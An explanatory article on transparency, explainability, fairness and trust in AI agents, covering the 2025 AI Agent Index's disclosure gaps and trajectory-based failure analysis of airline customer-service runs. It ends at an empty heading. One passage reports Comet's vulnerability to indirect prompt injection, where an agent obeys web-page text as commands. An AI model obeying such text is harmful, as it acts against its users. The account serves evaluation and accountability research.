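# Transparency, explainability and fairness as requirements for trust in AI agents

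## What agents are, and what transparency, explainability, fairness and trust mean for them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. They connect that model to tools such as a web search, a database, an email account or a place to run code. People give these systems whole tasks and often see only the result. Researchers, companies and lawmakers therefore ask that agents be transparent, explainable and fair, usually assuming that people can trust a system with these properties.

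The terms transparency, explainability, fairness and trust predate AI agents. Computer scientists worked out much of their meaning for systems that took one input and returned one output, such as a credit score. Some of that meaning needs to change when a system acts on its own for an hour.

### The agent loop

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into three modules. Perception takes in data, reasoning uses the language model to decide what to do, and action carries out the decision through a tool or another program. The result of the action then becomes input for the next cycle. They give programming as an example. Users of early ChatGPT pasted in code and got a suggestion, whereas users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can describe a change and leave the agent to search the project, plan, edit several files and run the program.

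Hiring is a simpler case, and it affects people other than the user. Suppose an employer gives an agent 400 applications for an accounting job and tells it to choose ten people to interview and write to the rest. The agent opens an application, compares it with the job description, enters a score in a spreadsheet, sees the entry appear and opens the next one. At the end it sorts the scores, invites ten people and sends 390 rejections.

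A little notation helps. Let s0 be the agent's state at the start (its instructions, its notes, any documents it has retrieved), a0 its first action and o0 what it observes in return. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey from the Vector Institute in Toronto, write each step in two parts. The agent draws an action from a policy, a0 ~ π(· | s0), where π gives a probability to every action open to the agent in that state. Then it revises the state: s1 = Update(s0, a0, o0). Because chance enters at each draw, two runs from the same starting point can part ways early and end differently. The whole run forms a trajectory, which Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write as

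(s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, ..., sT)

where T marks the last step. A trace is the log of a trajectory. It can hold every tool call and everything that came back, but it captures the states only in part, since much of what goes on inside a language model never reaches the log.

Older explanation methods deal with a fixed mapping, y = f(x), from an input x to a prediction y. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature of x contributed to y. This makes sense for a loan score. But suppose the hiring agent misreads a date on the 57th application and notes one year of experience where the applicant has eleven. The agent then correctly derives the score from the note, the rank from the score, and the rejection letter from the rank. A method that explains only the letter will correctly point to the low rank but miss the error hundreds of steps earlier.

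Chaduvula and colleagues argue that explanations should therefore cover the agent's trajectory, including why it picked one tool over another, why it dropped a strategy, and how it carried a false belief forward. They use this idea to build a method for diagnosing failed runs. They grant that feature scores can still help at a single step, but only alongside the actions the agent could have taken, the state it was in, and some way of joining the steps into one account.

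### Transparency

Transparency means that information about a system and its actions is available to the people who need it. Raza and colleagues use the word broadly, to cover insight into a model's internals, explanations for users, and records that an auditor can check.

| Question | Categories in the survey | Example from the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system show? | Goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies, outcomes | The work history as the agent noted it down; the score; the cut-off |
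| Why? | Faithfulness, usefulness, compliance, robustness, equity, auditability | So that an applicant can contest a wrong date |
| How? | Intrinsic (built-in reasoning records), post-hoc (explanations after the fact), mechanistic (study of the model's internals), operational (logs and replay), social (dialogue and appeal) | A signed log of each file opened and each score entered |
| When? | Design time, process time, outcome time | Before launch, during the screening, after the letters go out |
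| To whom? | End users, developers, auditors, regulators, affected third parties | The employer's staff, the software vendor, an outside auditor, a labour authority, the applicants |

The last row matters because an agent can be entirely open to its vendor and closed to everyone it affects. A statement that a system is transparent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom. The applicants are affected by the hiring agent but do not use it. For such third parties, the survey recommends population-level reports and a route of appeal.

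Raza and colleagues propose that the relevant people should be able to observe anything that can influence the agent's later behaviour. Access has to be limited to relevant people because the full log of the hiring run contains 400 people's career histories, and no applicant should see the other 399. The survey suggests drawing different views from one log for different people. It also proposes a standard record for each decision, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which would hold the plan and the alternatives the agent rejected, references to the evidence, the tool calls with their errors, any safeguards or group disparities that came up, and signatures with times. The packet is still a design, and the survey, which reviews other people's work, tests neither it nor the five-part scheme on a deployed system.

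### Explainability, faithfulness and plausibility

A system is explainable if people can be given an understandable account of why it acted as it did. A complete log is not enough by itself, because a reader may be unable to find the reason in ten thousand lines of tool calls, even if it is there. Raza and colleagues also distinguish explainability from interpretability, which is the degree to which a human can understand a model's inner mechanisms and mainly concerns developers, researchers and auditors.

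An understandable explanation can be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Earlier work often conflated the two. They describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, presumably because it gives the judge a reason to stop investigating.

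Tests with users cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users do better with the highlights because the punctuation marks warn them off the wrong answers, yet the highlights have no connection with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

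One way researchers test an explanation's faithfulness is to delete the parts of the input it names as decisive and check whether the decision changes. Similarly, if a hiring agent cites a missing accounting certificate, the employer can add the certificate and run the application again. Such tests rely on assumptions. Deletion, for example, treats the parts of an input as contributing independently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that nobody would ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, so they proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

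Agents produce several kinds of text that look like explanations. A chain of thought is what a model writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts. A self-explanation is the model's statement of why it made a decision. A work report is an agent's account of what it did and achieved, written when it stops. The evidence needed to check these texts depends on what they claim. A good trace settles a claim about events, such as "I read all 400 applications", but no log of tool calls can fully settle a claim about a cause, such as "I rejected her for lack of experience". Chaduvula and colleagues regard written reasoning as necessary but insufficient, because it is the agent's report about itself and can differ from what drove the behaviour. They would link each stated intention to the action and tool result that followed, and flag every mismatch.

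### Fairness

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how an agent treats people, or in how well it serves them. For the people an agent decides about, computer scientists commonly use three definitions:

- Group fairness, in the form of statistical parity, asks that the people who receive an outcome have the same make-up as the population they come from: if half the applicants are women, so are half of those the agent invites.
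- Individual fairness asks that similar people receive similar treatment, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, write as D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y): the chances that a procedure M gives to persons x and y may differ no more than x and y differ for the task at hand.
- Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, asks that a decision about a person stay the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group.

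Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals can conflict. An employer could reach statistical parity by inviting the weakest female candidates to interview, and Dwork and colleagues use similar examples to show that parity can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. Their own definition of fairness requires a measure of how similar two candidates are. They concede that justifying this measure is among the hardest parts of their approach, and they want the measure to be public and open to dispute.

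Bias has more places to enter when an agent works through many steps. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical hiring system that ranks one candidate above another whose experience is a better match, because the model has learned the historical association of software engineering with men. Bias from one agent can then pass to later stages or grow there. There is little systematic evidence on the problem. In *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026) started with 350 papers and kept 18 as relevant. These papers used "fairness" to mean three overlapping things: less bias between social groups, compliance with ethical and legal principles, and how influence and responsibility are spread among the agents. Seven of the 18 looked at gender and only three at disability.

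Fairness towards the people an agent acts for is a newer concern. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) define agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number. In their view an agent is closer to a delegate than to a tool, so a contest between two people can become a contest between their agents. Job applicants, for instance, may use their own agents to find vacancies and tailor each application. Someone who pays for a better model, or runs twenty agents at once, gains an edge even if the employer's agent applies the same standard to every application. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the less capable agent predictably loses in negotiations. Sharp and colleagues stress that agents could also reduce inequality,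 if cheap ones gave people help that once required costly experts.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and reliability

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty. Much of the research on it goes back to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that drew on studies of autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controls. They describe trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and has something to lose. They also insist that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior".

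Reliance is observable behavior, such as a personnel manager sending out the agent's letters without reading them. People usually rely on what they trust, but an operator may trust a machine and not have time to switch it on. People may also rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI systems less than human experts but relied more on the AI, because it was always available and they could ask it questions anonymously.

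A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that justify depending on it. One of these is reliability, which is different from a high success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, defined as a limit on how much harm a failure does. Two agents might each complete 80 per cent of their tasks, with one always failing at the same fifth and the other failing at any task one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. An employer can learn to work around the first agent's fixed weak spots. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser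 and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. When trust exceeds capability, people misuse the system. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. When people trust a useful system too little, they leave it idle, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust responds to differences in capability, and specificity, which is how closely it follows particular functions or moments. For example, a manager's trust is specific if she trusts the hiring agent with dates but checks its reading of foreign degrees.

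More trust is not always better. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they count warranted distrust as a good result too. Warranted trust can come from explanations that show how a system reasons, or from outside the system, through tests and the word of an authority.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibration requires some way of knowing which outputs were correct, but in the hiring case the employer will never find out how the 390 rejected applicants would have done the job. They also object that experimenters measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the machine's advice, though the concepts differ. A study that reports on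 trust may therefore have measured only reliance.

Whose trust is at issue also matters. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, compare a programmer who reads an agent's patch before accepting it with one who lets the agent commit the same patch unread. The severity of a failure and the agent's consistency matter far more when the patch goes unread. Their list of properties that justify trust includes verifiability, meaning that others can check, test or explain the output. It leaves out bias and ethics because, they argue, these concern an agent's general conduct and not a specific act of reliance. That seems reasonable for a patch, but for a hiring agent the list would settle only whether the employer may rely on the shortlist. It would ignore the applicants, who depend on the agent without having chosen it.

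Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. On a common view, trust is reliance plus something more, which for Annette Baier is the other party's good will. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems have no good will towards patients and so are not appropriate objects of this kind of trust, however accurate they are. Lee and See's broader sense of trust does not require good will from the machine, though it still takes the designers' intentions into account. They say trust in automation rests on three kinds of information: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). They report that studies of trust between people suggest that trust with only one of these bases breaks easily. A person who sees only an agent's results has little more than performance to go on.

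### How the properties come apart

Having one of these properties does not guarantee that an agent has the others. Suppose the employer makes the hiring agent's process transparent by letting every applicant see the complete trace of their own application, including each file the agent opened and each score it entered. The process is still not explainable if the log contains a score of 41 with no reason that anyone can make out, and it is not fair if applicants with foreign-sounding names keep getting lower scores than others with the same record. Applicants who read their traces would then have good grounds for distrust.

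Another employer sends each rejected applicant a clear and truthful explanation. One woman learns that an eighteen-month gap in her employment put her below the cut-off. But transparency is missing, because the employer has told nobody that an agent did the screening or which databases it searched. The rule about gaps also falls hardest on mothers who stayed at home with a child.

An agent could also treat equally qualified applicants equally, whatever their sex or origin, while keeping no log and sending everyone it rejects the same two-line message. It would be fair, but neither the applicants nor a court could verify that.

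People can sincerely trust an agent that is not transparent, explainable or fair, even when nothing in the system warrants that trust. For example, a personnel manager whose last three hires turned out well may forward an agent's shortlist without reading it, unaware that the agent skips every application in a file format it cannot open. She has no reason to suspect a problem, because she never meets the applicants it skipped.

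Some researchers hold that such properties are conditions of trust. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that if nobody understands a system, even a perfectly safe one, people will either accept it blindly or reject it outright, and will never have calibrated trust in it. Others hold that a good record is enough. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that an opaque military system that has worked as intended in every test can be trusted in most senses of the word, and notes that humans are opaque too.

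## What developers disclose about their agents: the 2025 AI Agent Index

People who base their trust in an agent on how it works or on its test results need information that often only its developer has. An employer choosing a hiring agent cannot know what safety tests the vendor ran, if any, unless the vendor publishes them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025.

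### How the team built the Index

Staufer and colleagues used the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to list 95 candidates, checked the list against others, and made the final choice themselves. To be included, an agent had to work with limited human oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own towards a broad goal, be able to change its environment, and cope with loosely specified tasks. It also needed some sign of impact, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least a billion dollars. It had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills, and general-purpose, which would exclude a product that only screens job applications.

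Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, and five are browser agents, which click and type on web pages. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which businesses set up agents for their own work.

The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. These cover the product, the company behind it, its technical design, the user's control over it, how it interacts with websites and people other than the user, and its safety. Seven members each took certain fields across all the agents, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They settled 37 discrepancies by discussion, then had GPT-5.2 search for mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand. They tried out some products but ran no experiments on how the agents behave.

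The 2025 AI Agent Index sent the companies their draft entries in December 2025 and allowed about four weeks for corrections. Only 23 per cent replied, and only four of 30 gave substantive comments.

### What developers left out

The 2025 AI Agent Index found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields (17 per cent). Most of the gaps were in safety. Of the 240 safety fields, eight for each agent, 135 (56 per cent) were blank, compared with about 8 per cent of all other fields.

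| What the team found | Agents |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| No documented practice of identifying itself as AI by default | 21 of 30 |
| A reference to a company-level safety framework | 15 of 30 |
| Published scores on capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 of 30 |

Some of these counts are uncertain. A chart in the same paper shows 21 blanks for internal safety evaluations rather than 25, perhaps because an entry can describe testing without giving results. The four agents with their own system cards, which set out the tests a developer ran before release, are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues list only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card, so the count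 of four may be too high.

Staufer and colleagues write that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, but they base this on finding no documented practice of disclosure for 21 agents. They did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may disclose it. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent.

Websites also have trouble recognising agents. Seven of the 30 agents have stable, published identifiers that a site can check, while six look like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from. Staufer and colleagues note that it is much harder to prove what an agent did without signatures.

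### Autonomy levels

An agent that can send 390 rejection letters unsupervised seems to need more published testing than one that drafts a letter on request. To compare disclosure with autonomy, the team used a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The scale's five levels are named after the user's role. The hiring examples below are illustrations.

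| Level | User's role | Who does what | In hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A manager reads each application and asks for summaries |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over | She edits the screening plan and scores some applications herself |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent scores all 400 and asks how to weigh foreign degrees |
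| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs permission | It asks once, before sending the letters |
| L5 | Observer | The agent acts alone and the user can only monitor it | It sends the letters and she can look at the log |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised in the background all day, so it has high autonomy but little capability. If developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, it is reasonable to ask them to justify it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels and ties higher ones to stricter governance.

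### Do the more autonomous agents come with more disclosure?

| Type of agent | Usual autonomy | Blank safety fields |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | L1–L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | L4–L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | L1–L2 while a business sets the agent up, L3–L5 once it runs | 69 of 104 (66%) |

In these figures, developers seem to disclose less about more autonomous agents, but this may reflect who makes the agents rather than how autonomous they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which routinely publish system cards for their models, make seven of the 12 chat agents but only three of the other 18.

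When agents are counted individually, however, the most autonomous ones have disclosed safety evaluations more often. *Further Details*, a summary on the AI Agent Index's website, places 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy" and finds that four of them disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself. None of the other 17 agents in the Index does. The Index therefore does not establish that developers are more secretive about more autonomous agents. It is worrying, though, that nine highly autonomous agents were on the market without a published evaluation of this kind.

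A further difficulty with enterprise agents is that no single company controls the whole system. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* separates the model from the harness (the instructions and rules around it), the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. In its example of an expenses agent, the harness might include an instruction to flag anything over a hundred dollars, and without tools the model could read a receipt but not file it. A safety test of the model alone would not cover the harness, tools or environment.

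HubSpot's Breeze agents run on HubSpot's platform and use OpenAI's models. Each customer chooses the settings but cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every use. HubSpot publishes compliance certificates and says that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but does not disclose the method or results. Staufer and colleagues conclude that much of the responsibility for safeguards passes to the customer.

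### Claude Code and Kimi OK Computer

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Kimi OK Computer, which is made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, each had information in one, the fewest of any agent. The table compares the main entries on the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* and *Kimi OK Computer* pages. The last eight rows are the safety fields.

| Field | Claude Code | Kimi OK Computer |
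|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | L1–L4, depending on mode | L3 |
| User approval | Needed to run commands, edit files or read outside the starting folder | The user can answer the agent's questions |
| View of the run | Summarised chain of thought and a to-do list | Highly abbreviated list of actions, no chain of thought |
| Stopping | At any time | At any time |
| Identifying itself to people | Anthropic's usage policy forbids passing Claude off as human | None found |
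| Guardrails | Training to refuse malicious instructions, scans of incoming content, permissions, blocked sites | None found |
| Sandboxing (confining the agent) | Limits on file and network access | None found |
| Risks evaluated | Section on agentic misuse in the system card for the model Opus 4.5 | None found |
| Internal safety results | The same section | None found |
| Third-party testing | A test of tool use by the firm Gray Swan, in the same card | None found |
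| Benchmarks | The same card | Only demos |
| Reward or reporting scheme for security flaws | Yes | None found |
| Known incidents | A cyber-espionage campaign | None found |

Moonshot advertised an agent that works alone for tens of minutes, has more than 20 tools and turns hundreds of thousands of spreadsheet rows into interactive displays. But customers could learn almost nothing about how anyone had tested its safety.

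All eight of Claude Code's entries are filled in, but they also provide less evidence about the product than they appear to, because four cite the system card for a model, Opus 4.5. The 2025 AI Agent Index excludes tests of a model alone unless the developer puts them in context. The Opus 4.5 card covers agent misuse and tool use, which is presumably why it counted. A customer who turns on Claude Code's auto-approve mode, which lets it take many steps without asking, would still want results for that product in that mode.

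### What the entries can and cannot establish

The team writes "None found" where it found no public information and "None" where it confirmed that something does not exist. Safety fields with no information are nearly always marked "None found", so Moonshot, for example, may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a documented safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues note that the others may not document their compliance publicly. Few companies replied to the team's emails, which leaves open whether the rest tested their agents without publishing the results.

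However, someone deciding whether to rely on the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Unpublished tests may make an agent more trustworthy, but they cannot give outsiders a reason to trust it.

A blank in one of the eight fields, known incidents, does not necessarily mean missing disclosure. The field was blank for 22 agents, and their developers may have kept incidents quiet or had none to report. Claude Code had an entry because of the espionage campaign, and an otherwise identical agent with no incidents would presumably have scored seven. Without this field, the share of blanks falls from 56 to about 54 per cent, so the main result still holds.

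Even filled fields may contain little information, as their average entry is 14 words long. None of the 45 fields is specifically about fairness, although the field for evaluated risks can cover it, and OpenAI did test ChatGPT Agent for fairness.

Users cannot learn what happened in a particular run from documentation, even if it is complete. The hiring agent could misread the date on the 57th application even if its vendor had published excellent test results, and someone would need the trace to catch the error. The 2025 AI Agent Index found that ten of the 30 agents give users a detailed action trace with a visible chain of thought, and six give summarised reasoning without details of the tool calls.

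Users can sometimes watch what an agent does even when its developer discloses little about its safety, as with Perplexity's browser agent Comet. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry rates it L4–L5 and describes a visible chain of thought and a trace of all its activity, more than Claude Code's users get. Yet the Index team found no safety results, third-party tests or sandboxing for it. The browser company Brave had found that Comet was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an agent treats text on a web page as a command. Someone watching Comet might notice it obeying such text, but would have no published figure for how often that happens.

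### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An older project measures disclosure by companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 indicators, and the average was 40. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for describing how it acquires training data, based on a passage that lists public web pages, third parties, paid contractors and users who opted in.

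That 40 has little to do with the 44 per cent of safety fields that the agent team could fill. Wan and colleagues score companies on what they disclose about their models and much else, including training data, whereas Staufer and colleagues describe products and give no overall score. An index of model developers also leaves out companies like HubSpot, which build agents on someone else's model, so a high score for OpenAI would be little guide to what HubSpot's customers can find out.

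Neither index shows a clear trend in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies did worse than before, but it also added indicators and made several harder to satisfy. The first edition of the agent index, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems and likewise found ample information on capabilities and little on safety. Staufer and colleagues then changed the selection rules and kept only nine of the old fields unchanged, so the two editions do not show whether disclosure has improved.

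As of December 2026, neither project appears to have a newer edition, and the entries describe products as they stood a year ago. Anthropic has since released Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the safety summary on its Transparency Hub still covers a model rather than an agent.

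## Explaining why an agent failed: airline customer-service runs

Test results show how often an agent fails, but anyone who has to repair it or decide which jobs to give it also needs to know why. Chaduvula and colleagues examined 50 runs of an agent working as an airline's customer-service representative to find what distinguished the failures. They also tried two older explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, first on an ordinary classifier and then on the agent's runs.

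### Feature attribution on job postings

SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods. Chaduvula and colleagues used them on classifiers that predict from a job posting whether the job is in IT, so the features these methods score are the posting's words.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many copies of a posting with different words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

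SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds a word to every possible set of the other words and averages the changes in the prediction. Suppose a classifier puts the chance of an IT job at 40 per cent when a posting contains neither "software" nor "accounting", 80 per cent with "software" alone, 30 per cent with "accounting" alone, and 60 per cent with both. "Software" adds 40 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is +35. "Accounting" subtracts 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its score is −15. The two scores add up to 20 points, the difference between the predictions with neither word and with both. In the real postings, "software" also raised the predicted chance of an IT job and "accounting" lowered it, while the ambiguous word "development" had almost no effect.

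Chaduvula and colleagues tested the explanations' stability by altering the inputs slightly and checking whether the features kept their order of importance. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted word counts, scored 0.86, and those of a small neural network scored 0.61. Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method could produce the same wrong ranking every time. The lower score may also reflect the neural network itself, if its predictions are more sensitive to small changes in wording.

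### Why these scores do not explain a run

The airline runs come from TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a marking scheme) made by the company Sierra. In each of its 50 tasks, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up bookings, follows the airline's written policy and makes changes in a database. The benchmark compares the result with an answer key and records a pass or a fail.

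SHAP could score the words that led to the agent's last tool call, but it would miss an error made many steps earlier, as it would with the hiring agent's rejection letter.

Scoring the agent's components instead of words does not solve the problem, because SHAP needs a meaningful result for every subset of features and, as Zhu and colleagues point out, agents rarely provide one. For example, an agent has nothing to reason about without its perception module, whereas a posting that loses the word "software" is still a posting.

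That objection concerns removing components, so it does not rule out Shapley values for steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) changes a step, lets the agent continue from there, and then divides responsibility among the steps. In an artificial test case where two steps were jointly responsible, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and assigned about zero to a third step. Shapley values can therefore work for agents, but computing them requires running the agent again.

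### Marking violations in the trace

Chaduvula and colleagues' alternative has three stages. In the first, they recorded the traces with the HAL harness, software that runs agents on benchmarks and logs every model call. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built the harness to make such tests comparable (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). The airline agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini.

Another model, GPT-5, then judged each trace using Docent, a tool for searching agent transcripts, and marked six kinds of violation as present or absent. It did not see whether the run had passed, so the result could not directly influence its marks, although it may sometimes have inferred the result from how the conversation ended.

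Finally, they compared failed runs with successful ones. Let f = 1 if a run contains a given violation and y = 1 if the run succeeded. Then:

prevalence ratio = P(f = 1 | y = 0) / P(f = 1 | y = 1)

relative success rate = P(y = 1 | f = 1) / P(y = 1 | f = 0)

The prevalence ratio measures how much more common a violation is among failed runs than among successful ones. The relative success rate is the chance of success when the violation occurs divided by the chance when it doesn't. A violation is associated with failure when its prevalence ratio is above 1 and its relative success rate is below 1.

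The published fractions fit 19 failed and 31 successful runs, with these counts:

| Violation | What goes wrong | Failed runs (of 19) | Successful runs (of 31) | Prevalence ratio | Relative success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | The agent loses track of the facts | 10 | 6 | 2.72 | 0.51 |
| Plan adherence | It does not keep to a coherent plan | 4 | 4 | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| Intent alignment | Its actions do not fit the goal or requirements | 12 | 13 | 1.51 | 0.72 |
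| Error recovery | It does not notice or recover from a mistake | 13 | 21 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Tool choice | It picks an unsuitable tool | 5 | 9 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Tool correctness | It calls a tool wrongly, for instance with invalid parameters | 6 | 14 | 0.70 | 1.24 |

### Losing track of the booking

State-tracking violations stand out because the judge found them in 10 of 19 failed runs (53 per cent) but only 6 of 31 successful ones (19 per cent), a ratio of 2.7. Of the 16 runs with the violation, 6 succeeded (37.5 per cent), compared with 25 of the 34 without it (73.5 per cent), a relative success rate of 0.51. Chaduvula and colleagues write that the violation "reduces success probability by 49%", but the counts show only a correlation between the violation and failure.

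In such a run, the agent's notes or plan gradually stop matching the database. An agent might move a passenger from a Tuesday flight to a Thursday flight and later calculate the baggage fee for the Tuesday booking. Chaduvula and colleagues call this a slow failure, because the early steps look reasonable while the inconsistencies build up.

A larger study supports the idea that agents often fail by losing track of what happened earlier in a run. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators find the critical error in 400 failed runs from τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark. They define the critical error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In 46.3 per cent of cases, this step contradicted something earlier in the run, such as a tool's output. Slightly more often, in 52.4 per cent of cases, it contradicted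 the task's instructions.

The ratio of 2.7 is less certain. Another table in Chaduvula and colleagues' paper gives 28 successes and 22 failures for the same benchmark. HAL's public leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, also lists o4-mini at 56 per cent, or 28 of 50, for the same cost of $11.36. If the violation analysis counted three failures as successes, the correct ratio is between 2.1 and 5.5, depending on how many of the three had the violation.

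Fifty runs is also a small sample. If state tracking had nothing to do with the outcome, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 3 times in 100. Because the comparison covers six kinds of violation, the probability that at least one would show a result this unlikely by chance could be as high as one in six.

The figures for the second benchmark, AssistantBench, are much weaker. The agent attempted its 33 web research tasks with GPT-4.1. Chaduvula and colleagues report 2 successes and an accuracy of 17.39 per cent, but 2 of 33 is 6 per cent. The leaderboard page *AssistantBench* also gives 17.39 per cent, which does not correspond to any whole number of tasks. The benchmark probably awards partial credit, with only two runs counting as full successes.

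Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that choosing the wrong tool is decisive on AssistantBench, because the judge found this error in 15 failed runs and in neither of the two successful runs, which makes the prevalence ratio infinite. But if the judge had flagged 15 of the 33 runs at random, it would have flagged neither successful run 29 per cent of the time.

### Why tool errors went with success

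In the airline runs, agents succeeded slightly more often when they called a tool wrongly (14 of 20 runs, or 70 per cent) than when they did not (17 of 30, or 57 per cent). The difference may be due to chance, since it would disappear if three of the 14 successful runs had failed.

Still, tool errors might not predict failure, because a failed call often returns an error message and the agent can try again. On two scientific programming benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Agents that corrected a failed call or missed instruction during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs. Agents later repaired 62 per cent of the errors other than the one critical error in each run. A false belief about a booking is harder to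 repair because it may produce no error message.

Chaduvula and colleagues also suggest that the agents with tool errors were attempting more complex operations. If so, the errors would be a by-product of effort or of longer runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) advises researchers to be suspicious when a supposed failure mode is more common in successful runs, because the judge may have been given a poor description of it or something else may determine the outcome.

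### SHAP applied to the violations

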